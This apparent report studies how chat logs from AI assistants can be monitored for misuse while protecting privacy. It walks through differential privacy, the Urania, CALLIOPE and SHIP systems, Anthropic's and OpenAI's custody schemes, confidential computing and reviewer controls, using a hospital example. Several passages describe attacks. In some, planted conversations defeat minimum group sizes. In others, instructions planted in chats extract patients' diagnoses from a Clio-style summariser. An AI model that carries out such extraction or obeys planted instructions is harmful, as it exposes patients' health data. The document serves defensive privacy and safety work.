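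A hospital that analyses every conversation can't rely on sampling for protection, but it knows who its patients are. An attacker can open dozens of accounts on a free chatbot. If the hospital requires 50 distinct patients per cluster, an attacker would need to control 49 portal accounts that belong to registered patients. If it requires 50 conversations instead, a curious neighbour with one portal account could plant 49 of them in an evening. Annamalai and colleagues' copy of Clio set its minimum in conversations, so their results don't show how well a minimum number of people would work.

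Neither kind of minimum guarantees privacy. Tamkin and colleagues used layers of informal protection because they found formal ones, such as differential privacy, difficult to apply to detailed descriptions. *Urania* (2025) and *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) have since presented systems with formal guarantees.

### Sorting messages into fixed categories

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, by Chatterji and colleagues, used labels from fixed lists instead of written descriptions. Software first removed personal details from the conversations, and then five classifiers based on language models labeled each message. The longest list had 333 entries. According to a summary from Harvard, no member of the research team saw the content of users' messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that only results for groups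 of 100 or more users left the study's "clean room", a restricted environment for sensitive data.

A label such as "health" cannot contain Marta's words, so an attacker can extract much less. Annamalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that planted conversations could still defeat the minimum of 100. If an attacker controls 99 of the 100 accounts in a group and none of those 99 mentions health, a report that 1% of the group discussed health must refer to the remaining person. The researchers have not tested this attack on OpenAI's system, or the possible weaknesses they describe in similar systems at Microsoft and Google.

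Fixed labels can miss patterns that nobody anticipated. If the hospital's list had no category for patients who halve their tablets, those conversations would be counted only as "questions about medication". The hospital can combine both methods by counting fixed categories every month and running open-ended clustering a few times a year, with only the privacy officer reading the cluster descriptions. When a cluster shows a new pattern, the hospital can add a category for it and share only the count.

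## Adding differential privacy to usage statistics

In the epilepsy example, correcting the total from 61 patients to 60 exposes Marta because both numbers are exact. Differential privacy adds random noise to each published number, so a difference of one could come from Marta or from the noise. This protection holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how many conversations he has planted.

### The definition

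Suppose a program M turns the hospital's data into a published result. M is differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only by one person's data, and for any set S of possible results:

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Including or leaving out Marta's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. If someone thinks it equally likely that Marta did or did not ask about epilepsy, a result published at ε = 1 and δ = 0 can make him at most 73% sure either way.

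The allowance δ must be very small. A program that published each patient's full entry with probability 1 in 1,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.001, but would still expose about 50 of 50,000 patients.

The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) stresses that differential privacy is a property of the program, not of the data. Nobody can tell whether a published number is private just by looking at it. The guarantee also covers only what Marta's own data adds. If the hospital's statistics show that a new epilepsy drug often causes blackouts, a colleague who knows she takes it may guess that she has blackouts, but he could have made the same guess if she had never used the assistant.

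### Noise for a weekly count

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the result. The Laplace mechanism, the standard method for counts, draws noise from a distribution centred on zero, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. The standard deviation of the noise is 1.41 times that scale.

Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients who raised each topic in a week, counting each patient once per topic. Each count has a sensitivity of 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the published number is within 3 of the true one 95% of the time. An error that size is harmless if 12,000 patients asked about appointments, and tolerable if 12 asked about driving with epilepsy, because the hospital would still notice if the number doubled.

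This amount of noise is enough because, at ε = 1, each step of 1 away from zero makes the noise e times less likely. A published count of 14 means the noise was 2 if 12 patients asked and 3 if only 11 did. A count of 14 is therefore e times as likely with the twelfth patient as without her, which is the most the definition allows.

Privacy losses add up over repeated releases, a rule known as composition. If the hospital publishes the epilepsy count every week at ε = 1, a patient who asks every week has a total ε of 52 after a year. To keep the total at 1, the hospital must use an ε of 1/52 each week, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 73.5. The count of 12,000 is still accurate to within about 1.3% most of the time, but the noise is much larger than the count of 12, which would be published as a negative number about 40% of the time.

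Simple addition is the most cautious way to combine releases. If the hospital accepts a δ of one in a million and adds normally distributed noise, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of about 38, which still hides the 12. A single yearly count would need a standard deviation of only 1.41, but the hospital could not use it to detect a problem that began last week.

A better option may be to count each patient in at most four weeks of the year. One patient can then change the 52 weekly counts by at most four in total, and the standard deviation of the noise falls to 5.7. The counts will miss some repeated questions, and the hospital has to keep a record for a year of which patients it has counted.

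Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a flaw in many implementations of differential privacy, where rounding leaves gaps in the values that the noise can take, and an attacker can exploit the gaps with a few queries. The hospital should use a tested library instead of writing its own noise generator.

### Protecting a conversation or a person

Many systems for analysing chats apply differential privacy to each conversation rather than each person, which gives a much weaker guarantee. If Marta has nine conversations in a month and the hospital protects each at ε = 1, her combined guarantee is ε = 9, which means her conversations could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 8,100. The combined guarantee matters because a blackmailer who wants to know whether she has ever mentioned epilepsy could learn it from any of those conversations.

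To protect a person, the operator has to limit how much that person contributes in total, so it has to know which conversations came from the same person. The hospital can tell from its pseudonyms, but the operator of a free chatbot cannot tell reliably because one person may have several accounts.

### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Google's *Urania* produces descriptions of clusters, as Anthropic's Clio does, but with differential privacy for each conversation. Its four stages are:

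1. Summarise. The system summarises and embeds each conversation separately, as Clio does. This uses up no ε because nothing leaves the system.
2. Cluster. A noisy version of k-means publishes only the centres of the clusters. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but keeps the assignments secret.
3. Count keywords. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that seem too small. For the rest, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the totals.
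4. Describe. A language model writes a title and a short description from the most frequent keywords alone. It never sees a conversation, so this stage uses up no further ε.

The last stage relies on post-processing, the rule that no calculation on a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee. Instructions that an attacker plants in a conversation can reach the final model only as keywords from the list.

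The Google researchers tested Urania on a public collection of about a million chats. They compared its results with those of a simplified, unprotected copy of Clio and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania recovered. Each ε in the table is the total for all stages, including 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics recovered |
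|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 90.7% |

Clustering caused much of the loss. With a small ε, the noisy centres often landed far from any conversations, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

The keyword counts are noisy too. One conversation can change five of them, so at an ε of 1 each count has noise with a standard deviation of about 7. Among 200 such counts, the largest error is typically about 25. A keyword shared by 12 conversations in a cluster can therefore rank below one that appears in none of them.

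The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the unprotected copy put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model that compared the two kinds of summary chose Urania's 62 to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because the model gave both kinds less than 1.4 out of 5 on average when it scored them separately. At the hospital, a cluster about medication could easily hide the patients who halve their tablets to save money.

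CALLIOPE, a later Google system by Cohen and colleagues, avoids the clustering problem. It counts keywords across all conversations, adds noise, drops the rare ones and uses a language model to propose topics from the rest. It then sorts the conversations into these topics and repeats the process within each. If ε is so small that few keywords remain, the model relies on its general knowledge, so the topics become broader instead of random.

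The comparison covered six collections of texts, such as bank customers' questions and film reviews, at settings of 0.1, 1 and 10. Urania could not produce a reasonable number of clusters at the low settings, even with twice as much total ε. CALLIOPE costs more to run, about $175 compared with $40 on a collection of over a million short texts. A hospital using CALLIOPE would have to check the noisy size of each topic, because a topic the model invented can look as plausible as a real one.

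### What a very large service can publish

Google has since applied Urania to its own users' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used the chatbot Gemini to make or edit images. It published about 800 clusters and the share of conversations with each of 21 features. For example, 65.5% of the conversations from India mentioned people or asked for them in the image. The total ε for everything published was at most 0.04 for a single conversation, and at most 0.36 for someone with nine conversations in the data.

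The size of Google's dataset helps to explain how the results stayed useful at such a small ε. Noise that ruins a count of 12 hardly affects a count of 100,000. Google also analysed only a random sample, so any given conversation was probably not in it. If each conversation has a 1 in 100 chance of inclusion, an analysis at ε = 1 gives an effective ε of about 0.017. The hospital can't sample this way, because a 1% sample would usually contain none of the 12 patients who asked about driving with epilepsy.

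To protect privacy, the researchers gave up the ability to read conversations and check the labels, so they treat their figures as indications of direction and rank. They also could not tell whether a user had come back, which a safety team would often need to know.

### A synthetic table in place of the log

An analyst with a new question every week would soon use up a fixed ε. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using all of it once, to create a table of invented records that statistically resembles the real log. Analysts can then query the table as often as they like.

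A language model first identifies the attributes needed to answer the analysts' questions, such as the symptom and the test the doctor suggested. The system uses noisy counts to build a tree of categories for each attribute, and a language model adds categories that the noise may have hidden. Another model assigns every conversation to these categories. Finally, an algorithm measures how often categories occur together, adds noise and generates synthetic rows with similar patterns.

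At ε = 1, an AI agent that could see only SHIP's table answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6% when it used Urania's output. The comparison favours SHIP because SHIP is built around questions known in advance, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. The answer key was also based on three-level categories like SHIP's. SHIP's accuracy was no higher with less privacy noise (53% at ε = 5 and 59% at ε = 10), so the noise was probably not the main cause of its errors.

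Chen and colleagues also tested SHIP on 112,000 medical chats, about the hospital's monthly volume. The invented table matched the real categories more closely than tables from simpler methods did, but Chen and colleagues did not report how many medical questions could be answered from it.

When conversations moved through several topics, SHIP's table contained too many short paths and failed to recover the long ones, even at ε = 10, because each exact path was too rare to stand out from the noise. The table would therefore be least reliable for a safety team looking for an attack spread over many steps. The hospital could have a language model write an invented conversation for each row without further loss of privacy, for example to train new staff. But the model would make up details such as a blackout at the wheel, so they could not be used as evidence of anything a patient did.

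### Monitors that publish results as the system runs

A safety team usually wants new figures every hour or day, which makes composition a constant problem. *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (Finkbeiner and Scheerer, 2026) addresses this problem for runtime monitors, which are programs that compute statistics from a running system's events. The paper's software reads the monitor's specification, calculates how far one event's effect can spread through the calculations, and adds the noise automatically.

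In the main example, people rate a service from 1 to 6 and say how confident they are on a scale from −1 to 1. The monitor multiplies the rating by three and adds the confidence, so a response's combined score can vary by up to 15 + 2 = 17. Each day the monitor averages the scores from the last three days, and it publishes only the lowest and highest averages so far. Each response counts toward three daily sums, so it can change them by up to 51 in total. At ε = 1, the noise in each sum has a standard deviation of about 72. This shifts the average by about 0.07 with 1,000 responses, but by about 7 with ten, which makes the average useless.

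One response could affect the published lowest and highest averages forever, so their sensitivity has no limit. The software therefore adds noise to the daily averages and calculates the extremes from the noisy values, which is post-processing. For long periods, it reuses noisy subtotals instead of adding fresh noise to every overlapping sum. Each response then affects fewer noisy numbers, and the results are more accurate.

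Finkbeiner and Scheerer tested the method at ε = 1 on invented reports of how crowded three bus lines were. Over 1,500 runs, the estimates closely matched the true figures in the daytime. They varied more at night, when there were fewer passengers, but were still close.

The hospital could use such a monitor to watch for faults in its assistant. If an update made the assistant cancel 400 appointments a day instead of 40, the noise would not hide the jump. However, the privacy guarantee covers only an event's content, not its timing or the fact that it happened, so it would not conceal that Marta had used the assistant. Because the guarantee applies to single events, it can hide one detour by a driver but not a daily commute. Finkbeiner and Scheerer suggest that a first monitor could reduce each user's data to a single event, so that the guarantee would cover the user as a whole.

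### Why private results cannot single out an offender

Suppose an investigator wants to use a differentially private result to test whether one particular user attacked the system. Let S be the set of results that make the test say yes. The true-positive rate is the chance of a yes when the attacker's data is in the log, and the false-positive rate is the chance of a yes when it is not. The definition of differential privacy then gives the limit directly:

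true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give an equivalent inequality relating missed cases to false alarms. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 2.7% of the cases that depend on one user's data. If 50,000 patients use the assistant and five of them snoop in other people's records, the test would wrongly flag about 500 patients and catch, on average, at most 0.14 of the five.

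No test can exceed this limit, because it holds for every possible set S. A second limit applies for larger values of ε. Swapping the two datasets in the definition shows that the true-positive rate is at most 1 − (1 − δ − false-positive rate)/e^ε. The table gives the lower of the two limits with δ = 0.

| ε | Most it can catch with 1% false positives | Most it can catch with 0.01% false positives |
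|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Because of this limit, no noisy statistic can replace the hospital's weekly count of record numbers for each account. The hospital could publish how many accounts asked about more than ten records, but at ε = 1 the noisy count could not reliably distinguish one such account from none. If 40 accounts did so in the same week, the jump would be obvious, but the statistic would not identify the accounts. An investigator would have to open the log to find them, and the privacy guarantee does not cover that step.

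The investigator also can't choose a value of ε that exposes attackers but protects patients. Ten linked requests, each twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user, multiply the odds that a suspect is an attacker by 1,024. A differentially private result could raise the odds that much only if ε were at least 6.9, and the guarantee would then allow the same increase in a blackmailer's odds of being right about Marta.

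### What a large ε is worth

Defenders of larger values reply, with some justification, that ε describes the worst case and that most people lose much less privacy. Suppose the hospital allows a total ε of 10 for a year of weekly counts. Each count then gets about 0.19, and the noise has a standard deviation of 7.4, so a rise from 12 to 40 would be clear. If Marta asks about epilepsy in only one week, her own loss is 0.19, which changes the odds by at most a factor of 1.2. Only a patient who asks every week has the full loss of 10, but such patients are often chronically ill, and the hospital has the most reason to protect them.

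The same ε protects almost nobody when it is applied to a single count. At ε = 10, the noise in one count has a standard deviation of 0.14, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the exact answer 99.3% of the time. The hospital's correction from 61 to 60 would expose Marta almost as surely as it would without noise.

Real attacks may fall far short of what the mathematics allows, but the test in *Urania* is too weak to show that ε = 21 is safe. *Urania* tested its system at that setting on sets of 100 invented conversations, and half of the sets included one sensitive medical chat. A detector was then used to predict from the summaries whether that chat was present. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 on Urania and 0.58 on the unprotected copy of Clio, so it barely beat guessing even without the protection. A more determined attack might do better, since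 Annamalai and colleagues extracted diagnoses from another copy of Clio by planting instructions.

Urania probably still protects people at high values of ε, but mainly through its design. The final model receives only a few common keywords, so it can't quote Marta's account of her blackout at any ε. The hospital could get much of that benefit from a fixed keyword list without any noise. If the hospital needs an ε of 10 or more for useful statistics, it should rely on the design, test it with planted conversations, and not tell patients that they have a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

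## Choosing who holds the log, for how long, and who may read it

The hospital can use differentially private totals to detect that something has changed, but not to settle a patient's complaint or identify someone who snoops in records. For those tasks it has to keep some real conversations for a time, and it must decide how long to keep them, whose servers should hold them and who may open them.

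### How long to keep the text

A thief who copied the log once would take 100,000 conversations if it covered 30 days and 600,000 if it covered six months.

Keeping logs for longer poses a greater privacy risk to patients who write frequently than these totals show. If Marta keeps writing nine times a month, a six-month log holds 54 of her conversations, with 270 identifiers in them. If the software finds 99% of identifiers and its misses are independent, the chance that it has missed at least one of hers is 93%, compared with 36% for a one-month log.

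The benefit of keeping text usually grows more slowly than the risk. If half of all complaints arrived within a month of the conversation, half of the rest in the next month, and so on, a 30-day log would cover 50% of complaints, a 60-day log 75% and a six-month log 98%. The sixth month would add as many conversations to the log as the first, but cover fewer than 2% of complaints.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary" for its purpose. The law sets no number of days, so the hospital has to choose and justify a period for each purpose, and tell patients what it is or how it is decided. The hospital can keep its monthly totals indefinitely if they are truly anonymous. The law allows longer storage for scientific research and statistics, with safeguards, but the hospital can't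 keep old text just because it might prove useful one day.

Providers' defaults vary widely. Google deletes activity in its Gemini chatbot after 18 months by default. According to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), Google kept chats for 72 hours if the user had turned history off, but for up to three years if a human reviewer had read them. The Ukrainian news report *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026) compares Google's new two-month period for private chats with its rivals' periods.

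| Service and setting | How long the provider keeps the text |
|---|---|
| Gemini, history on | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 or 36 months, or turn deletion off |
| Gemini, history off or temporary chat | 72 hours until November 2026; about two months under the new rule |
| Gemini, chats that human reviewers have read | Up to three years, under the rules in early November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
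| Claude, incognito chat | 30 days |
| OpenAI's developer interface, abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Claude's most capable models, business customers | At least 30 days |

Most of these periods can be longer if the law requires it or the company is investigating misuse.

Google's new rule will extend how long it keeps private chats from 72 hours to about 60 days, making its store of them about 20 times as large. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) describes a more welcome change announced with it in November, which lets users keep their chat history without letting Google train on it. Google gave general reasons for the longer period, such as protecting its services and users, but according to Сизов it did not answer questions about what had prompted the extension. Although some misuse takes weeks to become visible, Google has run the same service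 with 72 hours of text and has not explained what it expects to catch with the other 57 days or so. A hospital that wanted to extend its own log this way would need that explanation to satisfy the GDPR.

### The 30-day rule and its opponents

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, then Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on every platform that offered them. The rule affected only businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations for safety purposes. These businesses had to turn on retention before they could use the new models.

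By November Anthropic had extended the rule to six models. Its other models kept their earlier settings, so a hospital whose assistant mostly answers questions and reschedules appointments could avoid the rule by using a less capable model.

Many businesses refused to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the secret questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and that the company could lose business if its rivals did not adopt a similar one.

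Customers had objections besides the risk of a leak. Anthropic later explained that a business may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts if it lets another company store its data. Some industries also have strict rules on who may see particular documents, such as legal advice or drug safety reports. In those industries, an Anthropic reviewer could cause a breach just by reading a flagged conversation, even if the flag was correct.

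OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August, presenting it as a way to keep offering ZDR. Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR, but only for their own internal business applications, which may exclude an assistant for patients. The public beta of EFS opened on 23 November, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

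Competition with OpenAI probably influenced Anthropic's timing, but it doesn't seem to have forced Anthropic to give way. Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, and it could hardly have done that in 13 days.

### How customer custody works

Eight members of a group that represents the largest US banks' security chiefs helped Anthropic to design EFS. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to settle who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see and when a human may look. If the hospital used EFS, Marta's conversation would go through five steps:

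1. Storage. The model answers Marta as usual, and a copy of the prompt and the output goes to the hospital's own account with a cloud company. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps another copy after the transfer.
2. Encryption. The hospital encrypts the copy with its own key, decides who may open it and records each access.
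3. Automated review. Detection software reads a rolling window of conversations and compares them. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen passwords and agents that exceed their users' intentions. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the text.
4. Alert. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The hospital can feed these cases into the system it already uses for other security alerts.
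5. Investigation. The hospital's security team reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the detection software and the data stays within that company's systems. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company charges for storage and for each transfer. In the September design, customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review were three separate options, so a hospital should check that it has turned on all three.

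Under PSP, OpenAI can leave the text on the customer's infrastructure or store it on its own servers, encrypted with a key that its staff do not have. Its software compares related interactions and sends the customer a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity. OpenAI can restrict an account based on that signal without seeing the text. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can show it the relevant conversations.

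| | Ordinary retention | ZDR | PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Provider's servers, usually for 30 days | Nowhere at the provider after processing | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers | Customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Usually the provider | No stored text to encrypt | Customer | Customer |
| What automated review reads | Many interactions together | One interaction at a time | Related interactions together | A rolling window of traffic |
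| What the provider's staff receive | Flagged text | Classifier results | Category and severity | The customer's report on each case |
| Who investigates | Provider | Customer, if it kept its own log | Customer, which may share text | Customer |

OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's ZDR. Its developer documentation describes a version of PSP that does this for a particular model and keeps the text in encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers, which people do not review unless the law requires it. That exception may refer mainly to images of child abuse, but a hospital should ask who could decrypt the other logs. Under a stricter arrangement called Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read anything the classifiers flag. OpenAI notifies the customer in writing before applying either arrangement.

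Neither PSP nor EFS hides the text from the detection software, which, as DeepLearning.AI's comparison notes, has to decrypt whatever it scans, wherever the text is stored. The customer's key protects against a curious employee of the provider or a thief who copies the encrypted files, but not against detection software that sends out more than it should. When the comparison appeared in early September, neither company had published an independent audit or explained how its software would read the data. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper on PSP, and Anthropic has published one on the threats and controls it considered for its 30-day rule. The hospital's security team should check any such paper for a limit on what the software can send out and a way to verify that limit.

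Consumers get none of these protections. PSP is for eligible businesses and developers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it changes nothing for people with personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid. Anthropic likewise limits ZDR to certain business products. If Marta used her own chatbot account instead of the hospital's assistant to describe her blackouts, the ordinary consumer rules would apply.

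### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect text while it is stored or sent over a network, but ordinary software has to decrypt the text to use it. In theory, the hospital could avoid this with homomorphic encryption, a method for calculating directly on encrypted data. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that runs a language model this way and produces about 0.2 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that speed, Marta would wait 25 minutes for a 300-token answer advising her to stop driving.

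Confidential computing is a much faster alternative. It uses special hardware to process the data in readable form while isolating it from the machine's operator:

1. The processor reserves a protected area of memory and encrypts everything in it. Other programs on the machine cannot read it, even those that belong to the administrator.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code in that area and signs it with a secret key inside the chip. This step is called attestation.
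3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has agreed to trust.
4. If they match, the hospital encrypts its data so that only the protected area can decrypt it.

The same isolation can protect the model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that a provider running its model on somebody else's server worries that the administrator will copy it. With isolation, a hospital could run a provider's model in its own data centre without either having to trust the other completely.

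OpenAI began testing a service of this kind, Private Inference, with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. It is in alpha, an early test stage, and has no published price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026). *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds that customers' prompts and responses are readable only inside the protected hardware. Private Inference protects a conversation while the model answers it, and PSP, which OpenAI sells alongside it, compares conversations afterwards.

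The protection has known weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD chips. An attacker with such keys can forge an attestation, making the hospital believe it is talking to protected hardware when it isn't. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a remote thief lacks. The data centre's operator has that access, and is one of the parties that confidential computing is supposed to exclude.

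Other weaknesses concern software. Attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless, so somebody has to read it. Detection software also needs frequent updates because attackers adapt, and somebody has to approve each update's new fingerprint. Most hospitals would have to rely on an outside auditor for this. Anything outside the protected area remains exposed, including monitoring dashboards like the one attackers used to enter Phala. When something goes wrong inside, engineers can't simply look at the data to find out why, which creates pressure to build a way round the protection. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, names trust boundaries, incidents, appeals and software updates among the challenges.

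Tetali nevertheless argues that these methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access to the data, and the argument is convincing for detection software. Suppose the software runs in a protected area and the attested code can send out only one of ten categories and one of five severity levels. Each alert then has 50 possible values, so it carries less than six bits of information. Even malicious detection software couldn't leak Marta's phone number in one alert, though it could leak information over many alerts or through their timing. A hospital can check a limit like this more easily than a promise about how staff will behave.

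### How many innocent conversations reviewers read

A person usually has to read flagged conversations to separate misuse from false alarms, whoever holds the log. When misuse is rare, most flags are false alarms, even if the classifier is good.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the hospital's conversations involves misuse, and the classifier flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. Of 100,000 conversations in a month, 10 involve misuse and the classifier catches 9. It also flags about 1,000 of the others. Reviewers therefore read about 1,009 conversations to find 9, and more than 99% of the patients whose words they read have done nothing wrong.

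A stricter threshold would greatly reduce the number of innocent conversations that reviewers read. If it cut false flags to 0.1% of innocent conversations and detection to 60% of misuse, reviewers would read about 106 conversations a month and find six cases of misuse. The hospital would miss three more cases a month, but 900 fewer patients would have their conversations read. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile when the misuse is seeking free medical advice for a pet, but it may not be when someone is trying to open a neighbour's records.

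False flags also lengthen retention. If the hospital kept every flagged conversation for two years, as Anthropic's general policy allows, it would accumulate about 24,200 conversations, of which only 216 involved misuse. A patient whom the classifier flagged by mistake would have her words stored for 24 times as long as the normal 30 days. The hospital should return a conversation to the 30-day schedule as soon as a reviewer clears it, and delete it at once if the 30 days have passed.

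Reviewers can often clear a flag without reading the conversation. If an account has asked about three record numbers and the hospital's files show that two belong to the patient's children, there is probably nothing to investigate. If reviewers could clear four-fifths of the false flags this way, they would open about 200 innocent conversations a month instead of 1,000.

### Controls on reviewers

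Anthropic allows only a small set of approved reviewers to open conversations it holds itself, after a flag for potential serious harm or at the customer's written request. The review software blocks them from exporting, copying or downloading the text. It records each access in a tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress. Eligible customers can see records of access to their data.

A common way to build such a log is to include in each record a fingerprint of the previous one, so that deleting or editing a record breaks the chain from that point on. An administrator who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain, so the hospital should regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside, such as its auditor. This method reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, and none of these controls stops a reviewer from remembering what they read or photographing the screen.

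An access log is useful only if somebody checks it. The hospital's privacy officer should be able to match each time a reviewer opened a conversation to a flag, a complaint or a written request that explains it. Most of this matching can be automated. The officer should look particularly for reviewers who open the conversations of colleagues, relatives or neighbours. The access log is also sensitive, because it shows which patients the hospital has investigated.

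Each outside company that takes part in a review is another place where text can leak. OpenAI lists an external review platform among the companies that process its customers' data. The platform receives content only after it has been flagged and keeps samples only while the review lasts. A hospital should ask its provider what each company in the chain receives, when it receives it, and how long it keeps it.

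Outside assessors can check a hospital's monitoring system without reading any patients' messages. An assessor could run 200 invented cases of misuse and 10,000 invented harmless conversations through the system, count how many of each it flags, and see how long the hospital takes to respond. The assessor could also compare the access log with the list of flags. If a provider no longer sees its customers' text, staged tests may be the best evidence that its detection works.

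### When to involve the police

Zero data retention (ZDR) has an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material, which US law requires providers to report. The exception matters to a hospital because parents send doctors photographs of their children's bodies. In 2021 Google flagged pictures that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a medical consultation. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google did not restore his account.

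Companies have more discretion over threats of violence. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its reviewers may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In June 2025, it had banned a user in Canada over violent content but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for referral. In February 2026, the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case shows that a high threshold can leave a dangerous person unreported, but a low one would also do harm. If the hospital passed every flag to the police, it would report about 1,000 innocent patients a month, and others would soon learn to keep quiet about violent thoughts that a doctor could help with.

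The hospital should refer a case only after a person has read the conversation and a senior clinician has agreed that the danger is serious and imminent. It also has to keep misuse monitoring separate from medical judgement. Marta's blackout at the wheel could endanger the children on her bus, and in some countries a doctor may or must warn the licensing authority about such a patient. That decision belongs to her neurologist, who knows whether she has stopped driving.

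When the customer holds the log, it is harder for the provider to refer threats to the police. If OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, it can't tell whether a threat is a plan or a scene from a novel, and it has almost nothing to report. It has to depend on the customer to read the text and act.

### Whether customers can investigate themselves

Critics of customer custody can object that it moves the log without removing it, and leaves a guilty customer to investigate itself.

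The Stack observes that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A business that kept nothing under ZDR therefore has to create a store of data that could be stolen or demanded by a court. A hospital using EFS would mislead its patients if it promised them "zero data retention." DeepLearning.AI's comparison adds that neither company has said whether someone who sues the AI provider could demand logs from its customers.

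For a hospital that keeps 30 days of text anyway, however, the change is an improvement because it can remove the provider's copy without adding another. It also limits how much a single theft can expose. If a provider held the logs of 1,000 similar hospitals, one theft could expose 100 million conversations, compared with 100,000 from one hospital's store. Average losses would be the same if each store were equally likely to suffer a theft. But if each hospital's store were three times as likely to suffer one as the provider's, patients would lose three times as many conversations on average, through many small thefts rather than one large one. A hospital with weak security may therefore protect its patients better by leaving the log with a large provider, under strict rules.

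The objection about self-investigation depends on who is at fault. If a thief has stolen a hospital password, the hospital is the victim and knows better than the provider what its staff normally do. Customer custody works badly if the customer is the attacker, like the state-sponsored group that posed as a cybersecurity firm. The group would receive the alerts, learn what had triggered them and report nothing wrong. The provider can still block individual requests with its real-time classifiers and suspend the account without reading the text. OpenAI can also impose Safety Retention, but it has to warn the customer in advance, which gives a guilty customer time to leave. Both companies offer these systems only to eligible customers, so excluding such attackers depends largely on how carefully the companies check eligibility.

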